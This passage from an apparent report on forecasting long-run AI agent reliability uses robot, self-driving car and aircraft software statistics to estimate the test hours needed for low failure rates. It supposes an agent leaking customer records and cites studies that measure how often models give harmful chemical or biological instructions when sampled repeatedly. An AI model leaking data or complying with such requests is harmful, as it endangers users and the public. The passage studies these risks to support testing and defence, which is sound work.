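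The exponential result doesn't apply directly to software agents, because they choose among discrete tokens. But they still face the problem of unfamiliar states, because an agent editing a database changes the situation it will face next, just as a robot does when it knocks over a cup. The robotics company Physical Intelligence argues in *π\*0.6* (2025) that compounding errors matter less for language models because their output is static, which is true of a model that answers one question but not of such an agent.

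### Robots: success per attempt and time between interventions

Early field robots broke down often. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined 10 studies of 15 models of ground vehicle used by soldiers and rescue teams, including at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. If the hazard rate was constant, a robot had a 26% to 67% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, and less than a 3% chance of lasting 72 hours.

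The range is wide partly because the figures depend on what counts as a failure, as Carlson (2004) explains in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*. In two of the sources behind that thesis, crews could repair two thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody made the repair. The causes also varied. One study attributed half of all failures to the moving parts, and another attributed 54% to the control system. One set of trials recorded 35 failures in 32 days, but that gives an hourly rate only if the testers also logged how long the robot was running.

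Recent robots can work for much longer. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence showed one making espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. The accompanying paper, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives 13 hours, so the clock times may include breaks. Another robot folded 50 items of laundry in a home new to it, and a third assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. During training, much as in DAgger, a person took over when a robot made a mistake and showed it how to recover. The robots also learned from the outcomes of their own attempts. This training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

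The company puts success on these tasks at over 90%. This is consistent with a 13-hour run, because a robot can fail at individual tasks and keep working. For example, if a robot makes 20 drinks an hour and 95% come out right (both invented figures), it will spoil about 13 of the 260 drinks it makes in 13 hours. It can still run all day because a spoiled drink doesn't affect the next one.

Forecasting a robot's failures over a shift requires both its success rate per attempt and the number of attempts it makes per hour. If the robot makes r attempts an hour and each succeeds with probability s, it fails r(1 − s) times an hour on average. Under the compounding-error model, the chance of no failure in L hours is s^(rL).

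Google DeepMind announced the robot model Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 (Parada, 2026). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that humanoid robots running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, and placed them in containers in the order needed on the line. They succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. Depending on the line's pace, a 96% success rate could mean a failure every half hour or only two in a shift.

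| Success per attempt | Attempts per hour | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 60 | 19 | 25 minutes | Practically zero |
| 96% | 6 | 1.9 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 14% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 0.5 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 62% |

To have a 90% chance of finishing a shift without failure, the robot, at 60 attempts an hour, could fail only once in about 4,600 attempts.

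A failed attempt doesn't always need a person. If the robot in the first row noticed and redid three failures out of four, it would need help about five times in the shift instead of 19. Interventions should therefore be counted separately from failures. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes robot companies that report interventions in several ways. Weave, which folds laundry, counts interventions per load. That number fell by half when Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's early training. Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, reports that a robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with staff helping remotely.

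If that 96.4% is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean 35 half-minute interventions, one every 14 minutes, or three or four five-minute interventions, one every couple of hours. The difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave the robot alone overnight. The company's agent needed help 6 times in 300 hours, or once every 50 hours. If that rate is constant, the agent has a 24% chance of getting through the weekend without help.

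### What disengagements predicted about crashes

Developers of self-driving cars had a similar measure, the disengagement, long before they had enough crashes to count. A disengagement occurs when the software hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes over. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements every year, and newspapers used to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

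Ranking companies by miles per disengagement was a poor guide to safety. For 2022, General Motors' company Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo, Google's sister company, about 17,000. In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, misclassified the collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. One accident isn't enough to establish that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. But the disengagement figures didn't reflect the problem, which was how the car responded after a kind of collision it had hardly ever been in.

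Companies' disengagement figures are hard to compare because companies used judgement about which driver takeovers to report, drove on different roads and had drivers who were more or less cautious. One company's figures over time are a little more informative. Waymo went from about 1,200 miles per disengagement in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2020, while it was preparing to run cars without drivers. The figure then dropped to about 8,000 in 2021, probably because Waymo did more of its testing on the crowded streets of San Francisco, not because its cars had become much worse.

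Most disengagements don't prevent a crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars. At the 2022 rate, Waymo's test drivers would have had about 59 disengagements over the same distance, or 46 for each crash. The ratio is rough because the software and the roads changed in between, but anyone who had treated each disengagement as an averted crash would have predicted far too many crashes.

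Simulation gives a better estimate. In 2020, Waymo published a study of more than six million miles driven around Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers. Engineers simulated what would have happened at each disengagement if the driver hadn't taken over, and found 29 that would have ended in contact with something, in addition to the 18 real collisions. The company testing the agent could do the same for the six interventions. It would restore a copy of the database from just before each one and let the agent continue without help. If the agent gets through four of the six by itself, the person probably stepped in too early in those cases. If it leaks records in one of them, the intervention kept a harmful act out of the test data.

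### Fleet records

Waymo now has enough miles to count crashes directly. In September 2026, it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and notes that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers.

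The 841 is an estimate, since nobody can observe how people would have driven those miles, and Loupia cautions that it depends on the method. The independent study covered about 50 million miles and found a smaller advantage of 68%, with human drivers having 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's percentage covers only crashes with injuries and far more miles, so the two needn't agree, but both suggest a large advantage. Deaths are much rarer, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that measuring them would take hundreds of millions of miles or more.

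Crash counts mean little without the distance driven. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that the rate per mile fell and that most of the crashes were minor. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter by October 2026, with no sign that its safety advantage was shrinking. But a fleet-wide average can hide a local problem. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo crashes 68% less than human drivers, with Austin as the exception.

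Rates per mile also miss failures that affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Stopped cars blocked streets, and Waymo suspended the service. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have found nothing wrong, because the delay came from many cars requesting help at once.

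Agents that can ask for help could fail in the same way. If 20 agents each need a person once in 50 hours, one engineer can easily handle the requests, which arrive every two and a half hours on average. But if the agents share a password and it expires, all 20 will ask for help within minutes. The beta-factor method allows for such an event only if the tests have included one.

Shared software can also make many cars fail in the same way. That month, Waymo recalled the software in its fleet because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Every car had the fault, but it had not shown up in the injury figures because nobody was hurt.

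### What carries over to software agents

Based on the theory of copying, the company can measure how u, the work one mistake creates for a competent person who takes over at once, changes during a run. It can plant the same mistake in copies of the migration saved after 1, 10 and 20 hours, and time an engineer repairing each one. Suppose the agent makes one such mistake every ten hours. If each repair takes ten minutes regardless of when the mistake occurs, repairs will take 72 minutes over the whole weekend. If a repair takes ten minutes for every hour the agent has already worked, because more and more tables depend on each other, the total is about 44 hours. The error rate is the same in both cases, and the company can't distinguish them using one-hour episodes.

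An agent's familiarity with a state matters for testing as well as for training. The company can ask its engineers what they would have done in the states the agent's own actions led to, as DAgger does, and calculate the agent's error rate there separately from its rate in tidy states. Many agents have practiced recovering, since developers also train them on their own attempts, but the practice runs may have been much shorter than 72 hours.

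The company should also record how many hours involve each kind of work. Suppose only 10 of its 300 hours involved payment tables, and one of the 3 failures happened there. The overall failure rate is 1% an hour, but the best guess for payment tables is 10%, though that is based on a single failure. The company shouldn't use the overall rate if half the migration consists of payment tables.

AI agents don't wear out the way robots do. A motor that has run for 5,000 hours stays worn after a restart, whereas an agent can restart with a fresh context, though any bad notes or half-converted tables it left behind will still be there.

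The robots and cars also had more stable tasks than many AI agents do. The espresso robot makes the same few drinks all day, and an order packed at noon doesn't depend on one packed at nine, so a day of such work is closer to many short episodes than to one long run. Waymo's 271 million miles also came from short trips, and people can charge, clean and inspect the cars between shifts. Past driving predicts future driving well because the streets change little from month to month. An agent migrating a company's database is doing a job that happens only once, so there are no earlier runs of the same job to predict from.

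## How much testing a low failure rate requires

The 48% forecast treats the observed rate of 3 failures in 300 hours as exact. But the same agent could easily fail once or five times in another 300 episodes, so the company also needs to know which failure rates its tests can rule out.

### The rule of three

The calculation is simplest for a test with no failures. If an agent fails each episode with probability q, and the episodes are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − q)^n. With 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any q that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

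(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. Since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the upper limit on the failure rate is about

q = 3/n.

Even if all 300 of the company's episodes had gone well, the upper limit on the hazard would be 3/300, or 1% an hour. An agent with a constant hazard of 1% an hour has a 52% chance of failing over 72 hours, so the company still could not rule out that its agent was more likely than not to fail the migration.

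With the 3 failures the company did observe, the upper limit on the hazard is about 2.6% an hour and the lower limit is about 0.27%. The 48% forecast for success over the weekend therefore has a range of 15% to 82%, even if the hazard is constant.

| Success over 72 hours to show with 95% confidence | Highest hourly failure rate allowed | Clean one-hour episodes needed | Clean 72-hour runs needed |
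| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.96% | 310 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.15% | 2,050 | 29 |
| 95% | 0.07% | 4,200 | 59 |
| 99% | 0.014% | 21,500 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014% | 216,000 | 2,995 |

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with half the allowed hazard has only a 22% chance of having no failures, and one with a tenth has a 74% chance. The company can allow for some failures by testing more. To show 95% success, it needs 59 full runs with no failures, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. It has to choose one of these options before testing starts, because extending a test that is going badly makes it easier for a bad agent to pass.

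The checker matters too. If it misses half of all failures, a clean record supports a limit of only 6/n.

### When short episodes can replace full runs

The last two columns of the table describe about the same number of hours of testing, since 59 runs of 72 hours take 4,248 hours. But the two tests are equivalent only if the hazard is constant, because fresh one-hour episodes measure only the first hour's hazard.

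In principle, the company could still use one-hour episodes if it started 59 of them from the state of the work at the beginning of each of the 72 hours. The chance that all 4,248 episodes succeed is the product of (1 − h)^59 over the 72 hourly hazards, which equals the chance of surviving the whole weekend, raised to the power 59. This is also the chance that 59 full runs all succeed, however the hazard changes over time. But producing a real hour-40 state takes 39 hours of work, so the method saves time only if the company can create realistic late states more quickly.

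### Why 99% time horizons are missing

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%. One of the main contributors to its original study wrote for METR that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That matches the rule of three, since 300 runs without a failure are needed to show a failure rate below 1%. Five bands would require 1,500 tasks, while METR's January 2026 suite had 228. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task the agent fails at in real use.

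Scoring errors also have to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. If 2% of tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to complete them.

The company has the same problem on a larger scale. If its checker wrongly fails one good episode in 200, a perfect agent would appear to fail about 21 times in 4,200 hours. The company would have to inspect every reported failure by hand before using the result.

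### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit decades ago, when regulators asked for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

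Some failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

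Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system in which the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure less than quadrupled.

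A repair can also introduce a new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test results as evidence only for the version of the software that produced them. If the company rewrites its agent's instructions after a failure in hour 2,000, or switches to a newer model, the count of failure-free hours, strictly speaking, restarts at zero.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

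Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match human drivers' injury rate. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are plenty for measuring injuries, but they would fall just short of the minimum for deaths even if nobody had died.

Estimating a failure rate requires observing far more failures than showing that the rate is below some limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 failures. At a failure rate of 1% an hour, the company would need about 9,600 hours of testing to see that many, 32 times what it has.

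Ordinary reliability can still be measured. A company that can run 4,200 hours of tests can show a 95% success rate over one weekend, but not that the chance of leaking customer records is as low as one in a million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show. They noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt is then whether the simulation and the checker are right.

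### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three ignores everything the tester knew beforehand. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If the tester begins by treating all constant hazards as equally plausible, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the chance of surviving t more hours after t₀ clean ones:

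t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 300 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through 72 more is 300/372, or 81%. This is consistent with the 52% failure rate from the rule of three, which is the worst case the data don't rule out. The 81% is an average over all possible failure rates, weighted by how plausible each is after the test.

With x failures in the 300 hours, the same starting assumption gives (300/372)^(x + 1), which is 42% for the company's 3 failures. A common alternative prior, which puts more weight on low failure rates, gives 52%. The choice of prior changes the result by ten percentage points because 3 failures provide so little information.

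Real prior knowledge can change the forecast much more. Suppose that, based on earlier projects, the company sees an 80% chance that the agent's hazard is 0.05% an hour and a 20% chance that it is 1%. After 300 hours without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops to 1.4%, and the forecast for the weekend is 96% instead of 81%.

Most of that confidence comes from the prior, so the company has to justify the prior. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar a new piece of software is to its predecessors. They also show that a good track record proves little. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the tester knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

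In conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method, the assessor specifies only a few features of the prior, such as their confidence that the failure rate is below some level. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Prior evidence helps most when the test has no failures. With the prior beliefs assumed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), 69 million miles without a death would support the claim for which Kalra and Paddock required 275 million. In another of the paper's examples, with 43 deaths, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

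### Near misses and stress tests

Near misses are more common than failures, so a short test can measure them more precisely. The company's logs record 350 occasions when a mistake contaminated the agent's work. If all contaminations were alike, about 5 of them would last more than ten steps under the three-state model. Finding 15 would suggest that the agent has trouble noticing some kinds of mistake, even if none of the 15 had ruined an episode.

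To convert a count of near misses into a failure rate, a tester needs to know what share of near misses end in failure. That share has to be estimated from the few failures in the data, so most of the uncertainty remains. The share can also change, as self-driving cars show: disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, have predicted crashes poorly.

Stress tests produce more failures by making conditions harder. Littlewood and Strigini regard them mainly as a way to find bugs, because nobody knows how a failure rate under stress relates to the rate in ordinary use. "Twice the normal difficulty" has no clear meaning for software, whereas a civil engineer can load a bridge with twice its normal traffic.

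Some newer methods estimate the probability of failures while searching for them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a program that looks for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. RareTrap generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and searches for variations that are at least as bad. It repeats this until it reaches the severity of interest. If 10% of prompts reach the first severity level, 10% of those reach the second, and 10% of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. RareTrap produced estimates for ten open-weight models and two commercial ones with as few as 200 evaluations.

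However, the prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities should not be read as rates in real use. To use the method for a migration, the company would first have to describe how likely each kind of table, fault and instruction is.

### Rare harmful acts

Harmful acts also occur in runs that pass, so they need a separate test, usually with a much stricter target. To show that the chance of leaking customer records over the weekend is below 0.1%, the company would need 216,000 hours of testing without a leak under the rule of three, or nearly 25 years on one machine. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 customers running similar jobs would still expect about ten leaks.

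Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model that answers a dangerous question safely may still have a small chance of answering it harmfully on another attempt. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every question in the test set and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value among many more questions.

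The forecast assumes that when these extreme probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. For example, if one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6) and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4), the exponent has shrunk by a third. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would probably have shown no harmful answers.

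In the main experiment, the researchers generated questions meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

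The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

Jones and colleagues tested increases in scale of up to a thousandfold, and they assumed that future questions come from the same distribution as the tested ones. They acknowledge that people may change their questions to suit the model or use it for new purposes.

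### How the forecast can miss

A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, shows how much the second assumption matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts labelled as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when a model responds differently to a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them and may provide no evidence about them, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred.

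Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst results continue the pattern of its ordinary ones, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for safety did. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method.

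Measuring a low elicitation probability ordinarily takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by altering a model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was than the altered one to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

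Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when it gave only its single most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that handles customer records thousands of times in slightly different contexts is closer to the case with 10,000 attempts.

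Testers can make their inputs more realistic by taking them from past use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of an undesired behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. But this kind of direct sampling cannot measure very rare behaviour. Agents are also the hardest to simulate, because their actions depend on files, networks and other systems that the tester has to recreate.

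All of these methods were developed mainly for single replies. The company could adapt them by saving the agent's state whenever it is about to handle customer records, then resuming from each state many times to see how often the agent leaks them. But states saved from one-hour episodes would not include any that arise only on Sunday, such as one where the agent's summary no longer includes the rule about outside services.

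For harms this serious, Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that safety doesn't depend on complex software being extremely reliable. The company could block the agent's access to every outside address that the migration doesn't need. A block is simple and quick to test. If a script attempts 30,000 forbidden transfers in an afternoon and none gets through, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the block's failure rate for attempts of that kind.

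## Checking the prediction against longer runs

The company's forecasts for its database migration range from 34% to 88% success, depending on which curve it uses and which late failures it allows for. To narrow that range, the company needs evidence from longer runs, though it may not need many full-length ones.

### Back-testing

In a back-test, an evaluator hides the longest results, forecasts them from the shorter ones, and compares the forecast with the actual results. For a time-horizon curve, the evaluator could fit the curve to tasks that take people less than an hour and predict success on tasks that take them 4 to 16 hours. The evaluator should choose the type of curve before looking at the results on long tasks, since otherwise they could easily pick whichever one happens to fit.

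The comparison should use a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) is not proper. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing, a forecast of 70% misses by 0.42 on average, but a forecast of 100% misses by only 0.30, so the overconfident forecast scores better. The Brier score squares the difference, which gives averages of 0.21 for the 70% forecast and 0.30 for the 100% forecast, so the correct forecast scores better. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

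Nguyen and Fithian also use a score tied to a decision. Suppose a user hands over a task only if the forecast chance of success is above 80%. The score penalizes the forecast by 0.8 points when the agent fails a task the user handed over, and by 0.2 points when the agent would have passed a task the user held back. Every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of such scores at different thresholds.

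The table shows a hypothetical back-test. Success on one-hour tasks is 85% on every curve, and the agent then passes half of a set of eight-hour tasks.

| Curve | Forecast at eight hours | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 27% | 0.302 | 0.81 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 57% | 0.255 | 0.70 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better, so the result is evidence against the constant-hazard curve. Telling the other two curves apart would take about 350 independent eight-hour tasks, far more than METR's January 2026 suite contained. Grading errors make the comparison less certain still. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which a judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written tests but 32.4% of those from tests inherited from the original code changes.

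### Published back-tests

The curve comparisons by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian did not test extrapolation to longer tasks. The published test closest to multi-day runs in running time is *EdgeBench* (2026), in which researchers at ByteDance gave five AI models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as speeding up software or proving theorems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's average score over the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the model's average score for the remaining time. The typical error was less than one point on a 100-point scale for every model.

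An average over 134 tasks is much easier to predict than a single job, which is what a company with one migration has to predict. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* used the benchmark's public scores to predict each model's progress on each task separately. The forecasts started from the scores at two and four hours and used typical curve shapes from similar tasks. The median error grew from 3.8% at six hours to 10.7% at twelve hours, when 35% of the forecasts were off by at least a fifth.

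Both tests also predict progress rather than failure. *EdgeBench* records the best score so far, so an agent that ruins its work in hour nine keeps its score from hour eight. The forecasts reached at most three times the observed length, while the company wants to extrapolate from one hour to 72. *EdgeBench* fits its curves for 28-hour and 72-hour runs to the complete runs, so those curves don't show that the early hours would have predicted the later ones. Nobody appears to have published a back-test that forecasts failure rates in runs of several days.

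The company can run a small check itself with twenty 16-hour migrations, which would take 320 hours, about as much as its original test. Given 99% success at one hour, the constant-hazard, log-logistic and Weibull curves predict that about 17, 18 and 19 of the 20 will survive. Twenty runs are too few to tell which curve is best, but if only 10 survived, all three would be wrong. With these runs added to the data, the company would also be extrapolating to 4.5 times the longest tested length instead of 72 times.

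### Multiplying the stages of a long run

A tester can also divide a long run at milestones and estimate each stage separately. If the agent exports the old tables successfully 95% of the time, converts them 90% of the time, loads them 90% of the time and reconciles the totals 85% of the time, multiplying these rates gives a 65% chance that the whole run succeeds. This result is exact as long as each rate applies to the work as the previous stage leaves it.

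Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used this milestone method to estimate how likely models are to complete dangerous tasks that they almost never complete from start to finish. The evaluators started the agent ten times from a prepared state at each milestone, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at every one. Phuong's team treated all success rates as equally plausible before the runs, so ten failures imply an expected success rate of 1 in 12 per milestone and about 1 in 20,700 for all four. Their upper bound was below 1 in 2,700 (about 0.04%). By the same calculation, forty complete runs without a success would give an upper bound of 8.6%. The milestone method gives a tighter bound because it assumes that the agent must pass the milestones in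 order and that the rates can be multiplied.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested those assumptions in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. The method's 97.5% interval contained the measured success rate on nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order, but on three when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the estimates were too low because agents reached the answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. In a forecast for the migration, this error would make failure look more likely than it is.

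Multiplying the stages' success rates understates the overall success rate when one hidden cause, such as whether the agent has understood the old database, determines whether several stages succeed. The same is true when steps are positively correlated.

The product also covers only one attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the forty failures in the Gemini record to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They get at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. A company that can resume a failed migration from the last good milestone should therefore model the restarts.

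### Clean starts and inherited states

Prepared states usually cause an error in the other direction, because they are tidier than what an agent leaves behind. In ChainSWE, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more when each milestone began from a clean copy, but the best score on a continuously changing codebase was 38%.

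Peng and colleagues propose reporting this kind of gap as a "horizon residual", the natural logarithm of expected success divided by observed success. If a job consists of four repairs and each succeeds 80% of the time, the expected success rate for the whole job is 41%. If full runs succeed only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which means they succeed about a quarter as often as expected. A negative residual would mean that agents do better in full runs than expected, perhaps because they go back and repair earlier work. The residual doesn't identify the cause of the gap, and the comparison is fair only if the separate stages together get no more time, tokens or retries than a full run.

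Zhao found that models do worse on the same opening steps when those steps are part of a longer task. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain of 48 simple sums as a new task, with the correct intermediate value, and the error rate returned to the short-task level. In one experiment, the model got a 24-step task right 87% of the time. At that rate, it would get two separate 24-step tasks right 76% of the time, but its success rate on the full 48 steps was at most 22%.

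Engineers who simulate rare failures avoid this error with a method called splitting, from a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris. They run many copies of a system until some reach the first milestone, save the exact state of each of those, and start the next stage from copies of the saved states. Later stages then begin from the states that earlier stages actually produce, however messy, and in the right proportions.

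The company could start 20 migrations and pause them every 12 hours. If two failed in a stage, it would replace them with copies of two of the 18 survivors. Six stages would take 1,440 agent-hours, the same as 20 full runs, but 20 migrations would still be running in the last stage instead of perhaps 10 or 11. To study a rare harm, the company could instead copy the runs that had come closest to causing it, such as those whose summaries had lost the rule about outside services. But splitting doesn't save calendar time.

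Copies of one run also share its mistakes. On the task that Højmark and colleagues' method missed under strict grading, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven did poor work. Starting the next stage from those seven gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. Full runs succeeded once in 100 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Both estimates fall within that range, so we can't tell from this experiment which starting point was better.

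### What ten full-length runs can change

A few complete runs may be affordable. Runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, cost an average of $10.80 for 88.9 minutes. At that rate, a 72-hour run would cost about $525 and ten about $5,250. Staff would also need time to inspect the ten finished migrations.

Suppose three of the ten runs fail, and the company had considered three forecasts equally likely: failure rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. Bayes' rule weights each forecast by the probability it gave to the result. For a failure rate f, the chance of exactly three failures in ten is

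120 f³(1 − f)⁷,

which is 5.7%, 11.7% and 0.0009% for the three forecasts. Dividing each by their sum gives the 10% forecast a 33% chance of being right and the 50% forecast a 67% chance. The 90% forecast is practically ruled out.

The true rate is unlikely to be exactly 10% or 50%, though, so it is usually better to let each forecast move. The company can treat a forecast f as if it came from w earlier full-length runs. (Formally, this is a beta prior with mean f.) After three failures in ten, the revised forecast is

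(wf + 3) / (w + 10).

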